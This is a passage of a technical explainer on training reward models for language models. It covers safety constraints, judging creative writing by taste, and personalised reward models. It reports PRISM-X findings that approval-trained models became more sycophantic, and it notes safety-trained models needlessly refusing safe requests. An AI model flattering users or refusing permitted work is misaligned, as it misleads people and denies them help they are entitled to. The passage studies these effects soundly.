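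*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) turns safety into a limit. Raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and also mark whether each response is safe. The harmlessness judgements train a cost model, which gives unsafe responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. The policy then has to

maximise average helpfulness, while keeping average cost at or below a chosen limit.

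Training enforces the limit with an adjustable penalty on the harmfulness score of the model's responses. If the average score is above the limit, the penalty grows. If it is below, the penalty shrinks and helpfulness matters more. The developer doesn't have to guess a fixed weight in advance, and safety doesn't keep reducing helpfulness once the model meets the limit. After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful responses to the researchers' test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%, and evaluators also rated the model as more helpful than the original.

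However, the limit applies to the average harm score. If 99 responses each score −1 and one scores 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero despite the one very harmful response. A developer who can't accept rare severe failures also needs to check individual responses.

Mu and colleagues instead scored safety using written rules. Their method has five steps:

1. Break the policy into short statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains an apology", "criticises the user" or "complies with the request".
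2. Have a language model estimate the probability that each statement is true. The researchers tuned its instructions using 518 responses that they had labelled by hand.
3. Use a language model to write four responses to each prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable under the policy.
4. Fit a weight to each statement so that the total reward ranks these responses in the right order.
5. During training, add the weighted sum to the score of a reward model that learned only from helpfulness comparisons.

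Written out, the total reward is

R = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ is mainly the estimated probability of one statement and each w is its weight. For each pair in which one response should rank higher, the fitting loss is

max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)),

which falls to zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point.

The researchers compared this method with training on helpfulness data alone and with adding raters' safety comparisons. The results come from the same blind evaluation by the research team:

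| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Raters' safety data added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Written rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules removed most of the needless refusals but let some disallowed content through. About four fifths of the requests in this evaluation were safe, so the results in the first column are better than they would be on unsafe requests alone. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automatic check found no disallowed content in 69.3% of the first model's responses, 99.8% of the second's and 96.0% of the third's.

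Written rules are also easier to update when the policy changes. Developers can rewrite a statement and refit the weights in minutes, whereas raters' comparisons may need relabelling. A rule could require that any crisis line the model suggests serve the user's country, although the model would still need to know or ask where the user is. But the method needs a capable language model to check the statements. The largest model Mu and colleagues tested was right 93.6% of the time, and the smallest only 43.8%. Mu and colleagues also expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, because a list of simple statements doesn't easily capture quality.

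### Who sets the weights

Scoring helpfulness and safety separately lets a developer see which criterion decided a case and change one score without collecting new comparisons for the other. But the helpfulness score can still reward length or flattery, and the safety score still reflects the views of the raters who supplied the judgements.

Someone also has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Meta made this decision partly by setting the 0.15 threshold and choosing which prompts counted as safety prompts. *Safe RLHF* makes it by setting the cost limit. For the written rules, the decision is part of the policy, which Mu and colleagues assume the relevant people have already agreed on.

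Recent company documents describe more criteria, which require more of these decisions. OpenAI says in its 2025 account of the GPT-4o update that it trains models with several reward signals. In choosing them, it considers whether responses are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. It acknowledges that the signals' relative weights shape the trained model.

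Anthropic publishes a constitution, a document on how its model Claude should behave. Gaebler and colleagues turned the 2026 version into 329 criteria, about 60% of which concern being helpful or avoiding harm. This was independent research on other companies' models, so it doesn't show how Anthropic trains Claude. In each experiment, a language model scored candidate responses on the 89 most relevant criteria, and the researchers estimated a starting weight for each criterion from the model's rankings. They then changed selected weights and trained the model on the responses that scored highest.

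When Gaebler and colleagues gave more weight to fulfilling requests, all three models they tested became more helpful and also more harmful. Changing the models' political leaning had little effect on how harmful they were. Some qualities can therefore be adjusted almost independently, but helpfulness and harmlessness still conflicted even when each criterion had its own weight. The researchers say that their method doesn't determine which priorities a model should have.

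Even a score for comparing finished models depends on how helpfulness and safety are weighted. The combined score in the table above is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it treats them equally. By this measure, the model trained only on helpfulness data (95.8) beats the one trained with raters' safety data (91.7), although only the first produced disallowed content. If a developer instead adds the two error rates and gives disallowed content more weight than needless refusals, the model trained with written rules ranks first until that weight reaches about 4.5 times. Above that, the model trained with raters' safety data ranks first, even though it refuses about one safe request in seven. Developers of a children's homework assistant and of a tool for security researchers could reasonably use different weights, and so choose different models from the same results.

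## Checking whether the score can judge writing by taste

Suppose a user asks for a poem about the broken refrigerator that serves as a cupboard in their grandmother's kitchen. One poem calls it a silent guardian of family memories. The other quotes the shopping list still stuck to its door. Both poems follow the instructions, contain no mistakes and are about the same length. A reward model that has only learned to spot errors has no basis for predicting which one people prefer.

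Testing taste requires matched pairs, as testing for factual accuracy does. A developer matches two texts for grammar, facts and length, asks people which is better written, and checks whether the reward model scores that text higher.

### How WritingPreferenceBench works

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a test of this kind called WritingPreferenceBench. It has 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The refrigerator poem is one of its prompts. The team built it in four steps:

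1. Two creative writing teachers outlined tasks in 51 categories, from poetry and science fiction to advertisements and product manuals. A language model expanded the outlines into full prompts, and both teachers checked them.
2. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt.
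3. Eleven raters, four for English and seven for Chinese, completed eight hours of training and then scored responses from 0 to 3. A score of 3 meant creative and fit to publish, 2 meant competent but predictable, and 1 meant formulaic.
4. The team kept a pair if at least two of three raters agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least 1 point, and the texts had no other obvious difference, such as a large gap in length.

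The team then tested four scalar reward models and three generative ones, which write out their reasoning before choosing. It also tested 14 general-purpose language models as judges, without extra training, and told them to choose by creativity, style and emotional resonance. Across the two languages, the scalar models averaged 52.7% and the judges 53.9%, while one generative model reached 81.8%.

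| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |

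Ying and colleagues conclude that current RLHF methods mainly train models to detect objective errors, and that a model may need to write out its reasoning before it can judge subjective quality.

### How well the figures support those conclusions

The 81.8% is one model's score in one language. The six generative scores average about 65%, which is about 12 points above the scalar models' average, much less than the 29-point gap between the headline figures. In English, the scalar RM-Mistral-7B beat one of the generative models and matched another. Reasoning didn't reliably help the judges. OpenAI's o3, a model designed to reason at length, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which isn't, scored 68.7%.

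Only some of the scalar models perform no better than chance. On 1,200 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of cases, so RM-Mistral-7B's 62.6% can't plausibly be luck. It had learned something about what these raters liked. AceMath-7B comes from a project on mathematical reasoning, so its low score is weak evidence about what a scalar model trained on writing could do.

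The results table also probably contains a copying error. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, as well as identical averages and standard deviations. They differ only on functional documents such as CVs and meeting minutes, where the scores are 48.0% and 49.0%. Models so different in size and purpose are very unlikely to match this closely. Both rows are still in the version dated 29 January 2026. Leaving them out raises the scalar average only to 54.7%, so the main result holds. But these are the only two scalar models that score below 50%, and one of them is part of the evidence that larger scalar models do no better than smaller ones.

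Ying and colleagues also report that the models' scores are very unstable across genres. AceMath-7B, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. Nearly all the published percentages for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the test has only 11 Chinese poetry pairs and AceMath-7B got two right. A model that guesses on 11 pairs scores between 27% and 73% about 93% of the time. Score differences between genres with so few pairs are poor evidence that a model judges one kind of writing better than another.

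The pairs don't completely isolate taste. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 962 and 792, so a minority of very long texts accounts for much of the gap. The raters' guidelines also covered grammar, factual accuracy and following the prompt. These differences should have made the test easier for a model that scores texts by length or errors, which makes the low scalar scores more striking. They also make the 81.8% harder to interpret, because part of it may not reflect judgments of style.

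### Scalar models trained on stories

None of this shows what a scalar model can do when its training data contain the right comparisons. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested this using r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote on them. The story with more upvotes counted as the preferred one.

Votes also depend on exposure, so the team filtered the pairs. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, and the winner needed a clear lead. The winner also had to be the newer story, because older stories have had longer to collect votes. Among the remaining pairs, the longer story won 65% of the time, so the team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

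| Model | Accuracy on LitBench |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model trained on the stories | 78% |
| Generative model trained to choose without giving reasons | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge | 73% |
| Generative model trained to write reasons first | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |

The best scalar model was built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so a small model with suitable training beat much larger ones without that training. It probably learned to do more than detect errors, because when Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, they found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, and that bad grammar did not usually distinguish the losers.

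Filtering the data mattered more than increasing its quantity. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter scalar model on two larger datasets with fewer filters. With 395,000 pairs that ignored posting dates, accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that took dates into account but not length, it levelled off at 70%, and the model had a strong tendency to score longer stories higher.

The 78% measures how well the model predicts Reddit votes, and that accuracy carried over only partly to other readers. For each of 40 prompts, the team generated 64 stories with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o and used the scalar model to select the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Crowdworkers from the US and UK chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time. That is better than chance, but the margin is modest for the top and bottom of 64 stories. The drop may come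 partly from the change of readers and partly from the switch to AI-written stories, which probably vary less than stories by different people.

### Training data or scalar form

*LitBench* shows that a reward model that produces only a number can still learn a taste that many readers share. WritingPreferenceBench compares ready-made models with different training data and underlying language models, so it can't separate the effect of output format from that of training.

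Another experiment suggests that the training data matters. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick the preferred story out of four, where chance is 25%. Existing scalar models scored between 14.9% and 49.7%, and the best general-purpose judge, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. The team then trained its own reward models on about 100,000 pairs of stories. The one based on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0%, up from 53.5% when Qwen3-8B judged without this training.

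Some of the existing models scored well below 25%, which means they had learned to prefer something the test counted against. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models tend to favour stories by language models over stories by people. But in their own test, four language models ranked the AI-written stories, and people checked the rankings, or did the ranking themselves when the models strongly disagreed. In about 30,000 training pairs, the team assumed that a human story was better than a language model's rewrite of it, and checked this assumption on 20 examples. Part of the 75.0% may therefore reflect agreement with language models, or an ability to recognise their style.

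The best case for the generative form comes from Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, who built both kinds of reward model from the same language models. They tested them on 500 pairs of story continuations that professional screenwriters had judged:

| Underlying model | Scalar | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 51.8% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 53.2% | 66.7% |
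| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 54.1% | 68.3% |

The generative model was also more useful in training. Li and colleagues trained two story-writing policies with the same method but different reward models, and people preferred the stories from the policy trained with the generative model 62.7% of the time.

However, the generative model first learned from about 1,400 written analyses by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the scalar model had no way to learn from. The team kept an analysis only if Gemini's choice matched the screenwriters' and stayed the same when the two stories swapped places. The paper also describes the remaining training data inconsistently. The main text describes more than 4,000 pairs with screenwriters' choices, supplemented by pairs on which several language models agreed, but an appendix says that the preference data for both reward models came from language models. The comparison shows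 that the whole generative method worked better, but not how much of the gain came from writing out reasons.

In *LitBench*, training a model to write reasons lowered its accuracy by 6 points, although the reasons it learned from also came from a stronger model. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had more success with written criteria in *UniCreative*. Their generative model first writes criteria for each prompt, such as atmosphere for a scary story or warmth for a greeting card, and then chooses between responses. After training mainly on LitBench's pairs, it scored 80.7% on LitBench, compared with 68.8% for the same language model without that training. This is slightly above the earlier models' 78%, but the criteria may not be the reason, because the underlying language model was also different.

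There is therefore stronger evidence that training data limits these models than that the scalar form does. Scalar models without story data usually did badly on these tests, and two teams made large gains by adding it. But story data isn't always enough, since Li and colleagues' scalar models also learned from pairs of stories and stayed close to chance. Their task may have been harder because both continuations had to follow the same outline and use the same characters, which leaves fewer obvious differences between them.

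### Adding more general preference data

Collecting story comparisons is expensive, so a developer might hope that a reward model could learn taste from a very large amount of ordinary preference data. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained scalar reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, again using votes as the labels. The largest model had 72 billion parameters.

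More data made the models steadily better at spotting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. The largest model also improved at recognising correct answers in mathematics, coding and other subjects. On subjective tests, which used people's overall preferences as labels, the models soon stopped improving and sometimes got worse.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the models and the test raters judged responses by different criteria. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting, while many test labels still favoured them. The team therefore estimated how much style contributed to the choices and adjusted for it. The 72-billion-parameter model then beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most subjective tests, but more training data still brought no improvement.

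These results concern preferences between chatbot answers, not literary taste. The subjective labels came from visitors to Chatbot Arena, from HelpSteer2's raters and from GPT-4. In a smaller comparison of data sources, a reward model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board predicted the Arena choices with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for one trained on the whole site. Since mathematics answers alone were enough to match that accuracy, the Arena test probably doesn't depend much on judging prose. *WorldPM* still gives reason not to expect scale to solve the problem, because 15 million votes on technical answers contain few comparisons between a fresh metaphor and a tired one.

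General data can still be a useful starting point. When the team further trained the 72-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, accuracy on the Arena choices rose from 64.8% to 66.7%.

### Shared taste and individual taste

All the story tests so far measure shared taste, or what readers tend to like in common. Upvotes add up the reactions of many readers. WritingPreferenceBench's raters practised on 50 examples with agreed scores and discussed their disagreements, which teaches them to judge alike. Its rule that two of three raters must agree also hides differences. If three people toss coins to choose between two poems, at least two will always agree, and each person will be in the majority 75% of the time. The benchmark's minimum score gap makes its filter stricter than the two-of-three rule alone, but a pair can still pass when one rater prefers the other text.

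Readers share some taste, since a reward model could not reach 78% accuracy on new Reddit stories if votes were random. Fein and colleagues also cite psychological research in which expert writers agreed closely when ranking poetry and prose. But a model can predict the average reader's choice well and still be wrong about many individual readers.

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much readers differ in their taste in writing. Sixty people each read 100 pairs of passages of about 150 words and chose the passage they preferred from each pair. The passages came from old and modern fiction, poetry, Reddit stories and workshop pieces by expert writers, and language models wrote some of them. Participants also answered a survey about how much, why and in which genres they read, and how much they valued 12 qualities such as original style, rich characters and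 a surprising plot.

Readers agreed only slightly with one another, both in their choices and in their survey answers. Training a separate small model for each reader gave the most accurate predictions. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices 75.8% of the time, and one trained on 15 choices did so about 70% of the time. When the team instead combined readers' choices by majority vote, the best model predicted the majority's choice 67.7% of the time. A general-purpose language model did about as well without using any of the data.

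The gap between 75.8% and 67.7% suggests that readers have consistent tastes which a majority vote cancels out. It doesn't show how much accuracy personalisation adds, because the first figure is accuracy on one person's choices and the second is accuracy on a majority's. The 60 readers made 6,000 choices on about 2,000 pairs, or roughly three per pair, so one reader could often change the majority. Most passages were also paired at random, so a personal model could do well by learning that someone prefers modern prose to Victorian novels, which is easier than predicting which of two refrigerator poems they would like.

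Readers' survey answers about their own taste contained some relevant information, but a model that used them along with the choices was not consistently better than one that learned only from a single reader's choices. This may be partly because 150-word passages have little room for a plot, so readers who like gripping plots couldn't show it in their choices. People may also mean different things by "original style". A developer who asks new users to tick their favourite genres should therefore check whether the answers predict anything before relying on them.

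Some of the variation is between groups of readers. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, modelled individual readers' preferences from measurable features of the texts and sorted the readers' profiles into two clusters. General readers mostly fell into one, and critics and other experts into the other, although the method did not use information about their backgrounds. Literature students were spread over both. The readers came from five separate datasets, so differences between the texts may account for part of the split. Still, a developer who hires screenwriters to label stories for a general audience may end up with a reward model that reflects the screenwriters' preferences rather than the audience's.

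### Whether optimising for shared taste makes writing more uniform

Optimisation can make a model overuse something that readers only mildly prefer. Suppose a model ends its stories in ten different ways, each equally often. One is a twist, which 60% of readers prefer to each of the other nine, and readers like those nine equally. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the twist a reward about 0.41 higher than the others. If the drift penalty τ is 1, the ideal policy uses the twist in about 14% of stories. If τ is 0.1, it uses the twist in more than 86%. Most readers would prefer any one of these twist endings to an alternative, but someone who reads ten stories will get about the same ending nearly every time. The reward model scores one story at a time, so it cannot penalise the repetition.

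Whether this explains the sameness of AI writing is less certain. Chung and colleagues say uniform text is a commonly reported problem and that one reported cause is fitting reward models to pooled preferences, but they didn't test this. Wei and colleagues blame an earlier stage of training, though both explanations could be right. They think that learning to predict likely words already pushes language models towards safe, interchangeable phrasing.

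Shared taste also doesn't have to favour a single kind of writing. The Reddit voters liked surprise. In WritingPreferenceBench, the preferred texts varied much more in length than the rejected ones, which Ying and colleagues take as a sign that good writing comes in more forms than formulaic writing. However, length is a very rough measure of variety, and a preference for surprise can wear out, because a twist no longer surprises readers once every story has one.

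The usual evaluations would not detect the problem. In *Rewarding Creativity*, people preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's in 72.4% of comparisons. This is good evidence that optimising for a shared taste can improve individual stories. But evaluators compared only two stories at a time, so a model that told the same excellent story for every prompt could also have won.

To check for uniformity, a developer can generate 50 stories for each of several prompts before and after training against the reward model, and count the different premises, endings and narrators. If the stories were already alike before training, the reward model isn't the original cause. If variety falls during training, the developer can repeat the run with a larger τ and measure how much quality the model loses by keeping more of the variety.

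## Fitting the score to a particular person

A pooled score ranks the same responses in the same order for everyone. A personalised reward model takes the user as an extra input, so the score changes from r(prompt, response) to r(user, prompt, response). The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(user u prefers A to B) = σ(r(u, x, A) − r(u, x, B)),

where x is the prompt.

In the earlier example of feedback on a short story, a pooled score could match only 58% of users' choices, while a score that used each user's group could match 90%. Real users aren't labeled by group, so the system has to infer what they like from their choices, their earlier requests or their own description of themselves.

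### A user vector inferred from a few choices

One approach compresses a person's choices into a short list of numbers, called a user vector. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, do this in three steps:

1. A language model turns the two responses in each of the user's comparisons into lists of numbers. The method keeps their average, which reflects what the responses have in common, and their difference, which reflects the preference.
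2. A small neural network turns each comparison into an estimate of the user's vector, with a variance that expresses how uncertain the estimate is.
3. The method averages these estimates, weighting each one by 1 divided by its variance, so that clearer choices count for more.

Suppose one number in the vector measures how much the user likes bluntness. One comparison gives an estimate of 2 with a variance of 1, and a less clear one gives −1 with a variance of 2. The combined estimate is

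(2/1 − 1/2) / (1/1 + 1/2) = 1,

and its variance is 1 / (1/1 + 1/2), or about 0.67. Each new comparison lowers the variance, so the system can tell that it knows less about someone with three choices than about someone with thirty.

The network learns from many people how choices relate to preferences, so it needs no further training when a new user arrives. A simpler method learns and stores a vector for each known user and gives new users a generic one.

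### A weighted mix of shared components

The second approach assumes that people care about the same few qualities but give them different weights. The reward model learns K component scores, φ₁ to φ_K, which are the same for everyone, and each user u has a weight for each component:

r(u, x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y).

Suppose there are two components, directness and warmth, and two users, Ana and Ben. Ana's weights are 0.8 for directness and 0.2 for warmth, and Ben's are the reverse. The two pieces of feedback on a short story then score as follows:

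| Response | Directness | Warmth | Score for Ana | Score for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Gentle | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Each response has the same component scores for Ana and Ben. For Ana, the blunt response leads by 1 point, so the model predicts a 73% chance that she will choose it. For Ben, the gentle response leads by 2 points, so the predicted chance that he will choose the blunt one is 12%.

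Developers fit the components and weights together, using the Bradley–Terry loss on all users' choices. For a new user, they keep the components fixed and estimate only that person's weights. If the user is at first equally likely to resemble Ana or Ben, one choice of a blunt response raises the probability that they have Ana's weights to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 86%. A second such choice raises it to 97%. Real users don't fall into two types, so estimating their weights usually takes many more choices.

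The two approaches can work together. Lee and colleagues compare the user vector with a set of shared preference styles and give more weight to the components of styles closer to the user.

Learned components rarely have clear names like "directness". *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can combine the components into different ones and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any prediction. Whether weights can be negative also matters. An earlier method, LoRe, allows only positive weights, so with a single component it ranks responses the same way for everyone. In a synthetic test where users had opposite preferences, LoRe with one component scored 51%, and a version that allowed negative weights scored 89%.

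Developers who want readable weights can choose the components in advance. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) start with equal weights on named qualities and adjust them to fit comparisons collected from the user beforehand. They then use the weights to merge language models that each specialise in one quality. With 100 comparisons per simulated user, the personalised models beat an equally weighted merge in 91.7% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, but in only 64.3% for stories. The method also gives the uncertainty of each weight, which matters because a user's comparisons provide no direct evidence about a quality in which the responses never differ.

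### A written description of the user

The third approach describes the user in words and gives the description to a judge, usually a generative reward model. It works roughly like this:

1. Collect the person's earlier requests, choices or stated preferences in a user profile.
2. Select the entries that are relevant to the new request.
3. Have a language model turn them into criteria for this request.
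4. Give the judge the criteria along with the prompt and the responses.

Suppose someone who asked last month about flying with a toddler now asks for a plan for a weekend in Lisbon. The third step might produce the criteria "keeps walks short" and "leaves time for a nap". A judge using these criteria can prefer a plan with two sights a day to a fuller one that a comparison that ignores the person's history would favour.

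Users can read and correct a written profile, which they can't easily do with a vector. But the profile may contain private details that a few weights would leave out, and the judge has to read it every time it scores a response.

### Data that record who chose what

Many widely used datasets, including Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons, are of limited use for personalisation because they lack the stable user identifiers that PRISM and Community Alignment provide.

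PRISM, described in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on responses from 21 language models. Participants first completed a survey about themselves and wrote a few sentences on how they wanted an AI to behave. They then wrote their own prompts and rated up to four responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation. PRISM's researchers told the models to answer in under 50 words, which limits the effect of length but leaves little room for style.

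Community Alignment is larger, with about 15,000 people in five countries. Its responses also differ more in content than PRISM's do.

PRISM and Community Alignment are large datasets, but they contain little data for each person. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reports about 57,900 usable pairs from 1,400 people in PRISM, or roughly 41 each. A balanced English subset of Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs from 770 people, or 178 each. But when someone picks the best of four responses, that choice counts as three pairs, so a typical person in the subset made only about 60 separate choices.

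With so little data per person, a reward model can easily learn patterns other than that person's preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on PRISM relied heavily on recognising which language model had written a response. Those trained on Community Alignment memorised the choices of a group of less-educated users, who came almost entirely from a second wave of recruitment. A personalised model could therefore appear to have learned its users' preferences when it has instead learned differences in how they joined the study.

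A formatting error can have an even larger effect. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's published code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone. When they fixed this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model it started from.

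### Whether the personal part improves predictions

Lee and colleagues compared their method with a pooled Bradley–Terry model and with earlier personalised methods. Two of the datasets were PRISM and PersonalLLM, whose users are simulated:

| Method | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 90.4% | 60.1% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 86.6% | 59.2% |
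| PAL | 89.0% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 60.0% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 95.3% | 61.8% |

On PersonalLLM, the new method was almost 5 points more accurate than the pooled model. On real people's choices in PRISM, the gain was only 1.7 points, and two of the three earlier methods did slightly worse than the pooled model. Some of the gain may come from the new method's training loss, which gives less weight to uncertain cases. With the ordinary loss, its accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%.

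Eldagla and colleagues measured the personal part directly. They split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part,

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is the individual's departure from it. After fitting both, they set every δ_u to zero and tested the model again. On Community Alignment, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. The personal part didn't help for users with more than 200 pairs either. For new users with only five pairs, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points because it fitted noise.

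They also tried predicting each user's choices with a different user's weights. If personalisation works, a user's own weights should predict their choices better than another user's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, there was almost no difference. On synthetic data with built-in individual preferences, users' own weights were about 40 points more accurate.

The synthetic result shows that the method can detect strong individual preferences, but it could miss weaker ones. Eldagla and colleagues also used fixed representations from a single reward model, which may leave out the features that matter to individuals. Their finding doesn't rule out individual preferences, and the earlier study of 60 readers, who each made 100 choices, found fairly consistent personal tastes in literature. The passages in that study ranged from old novels to Reddit stories, so they probably gave readers more to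 disagree about than PRISM's 50-word answers did.

### PRISM-X: testing personalised models with real users

Predicting old choices is only a partial test of personalisation. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- the original Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters
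- the same model after further training on everyone's PRISM choices
- a version that also learned a separate vector for each user
- a Llama model that received a written description of the user, based either on demographics alone or on demographics and a summary of their PRISM data

The two trained versions used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant directly to make chosen responses more likely than rejected ones, without a separate reward model. The experiment therefore tests personalised training in general, not the accuracy of a personalised reward model.

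| Model | Chosen after the first response | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Personal vector | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Most of the improvement in ratings came from training on PRISM, and the personal vector added only about 1.5 points out of 100. When participants ranked the models after the conversations, the difference between the personal and pooled versions wasn't statistically significant.

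One possible reason is that prompts already reveal a lot about the person. Someone who asks how to explain a funeral to a six-year-old probably wants a gentle answer, and a pooled model can learn this without knowing who is asking. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that participants may have returned with topics and styles similar to those in the training data. Two years later, 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they wrote in 2023 still applied.

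The poor result for written descriptions calls for more caution. Descriptions with only demographics did worst, with an average rating of 52. Those that included the summary averaged 59, about the same as the original model. Models given a description wrote the shortest responses, which accounts for much of the penalty. The researchers used small models and didn't optimise the prompts, and they expect the method to work better with leading models.

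### Flattery and privacy

PRISM-X also shows that training on people's approval can reinforce sycophancy. An automatic grader scored the trained models, pooled and personal together, half a point higher for sycophancy on a 10-point scale. They also behaved more like a friend and gave more specific answers. Participants liked all three traits. Among responses of equal length, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating about 2.2 points higher, though the association with specificity was about twice as strong.

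A personalised score could make flattery harder to notice, because the model can learn which kind of praise works on each user, whereas a pooled model has to flatter everyone in much the same way. PRISM-X doesn't show that this happened, because the relevant analysis combined the two trained models. A developer can check for it by measuring sycophancy separately for each user and testing whether it rises as the system collects more of that user's choices.

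Participants also rated different sources of information for personalisation on usefulness, comfort and the control they left to users. On a 100-point scale, methods based on what users deliberately provide, such as ratings and stated preferences, averaged 74. Methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 52. People considered chat history useful but disliked the loss of control. These answers reflect people's comfort, not what would happen if the data leaked, but they suggest asking users to choose between responses before searching their old conversations.

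### Simulated users

Real participants are expensive, so researchers often test personalisation on users simulated by language models. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o, giving it each participant's survey answers and self-description.

The simulated users' overall ratings of the four models closely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.98 or higher, but they were much worse at predicting individual preferences. Given a participant's actual conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite model 40.1% of the time, where chance is 25%. When it held its own conversations instead, its accuracy fell to 32.3%. Participants ranked their highest-rated model first in only 68.8% of cases, which limits how well any method could predict their favourite.

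The simulated users also behaved differently from people. In their own conversations, they ranked the first-listed model best 44.9% of the time and the last-listed model best 7.2% of the time, although the order was random. They flattered the assistant more and chose safer topics, such as remote work, while people brought up abortion and immigration.

A good result with simulated users can therefore show that a method is better on average without showing that it fits individual users. The study used a fairly basic simulation, and newer methods may do better. But the gap between PersonalLLM and PRISM in Lee and colleagues' results is a good reason to test any personalised model on real people before relying on it.

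### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models, rather than assistants as PRISM-X did. It uses 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with up to ten of the user's earlier posts and a list of criteria that an answer should meet for that user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the criteria and another that avoided them.

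In one example, the criteria include communicating with a supervisor. The preferred answer encourages the user to have a planned conversation with their supervisor, while the rejected answer covers only technical matters.

Gemini 3 Flash achieved the best score, 75.94%, on lifestyle questions. It scored 72.36% on arts and 75.51% on society. Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personalisation, but by default the models didn't see the user profile, so their scores measure how often they pick the right answer without knowing anything about the user. When Gemini 3 Flash received the profile and the true criteria, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the main difficulty is finding out what the user wants.

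Adding the raw profile to the prompt made ordinary reward models less accurate. They had been trained to judge answers to a question, but not to infer what ten old posts imply about a new one. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model to turn the posts into likely criteria, and gave the reward models those criteria instead of the posts. This recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the scores without a profile. Training reward models with profiles can also help. For personalised reward models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, adding the profile improved 12 of 15 results, though the effect was mixed for a smaller model.

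The benchmark has several weaknesses:

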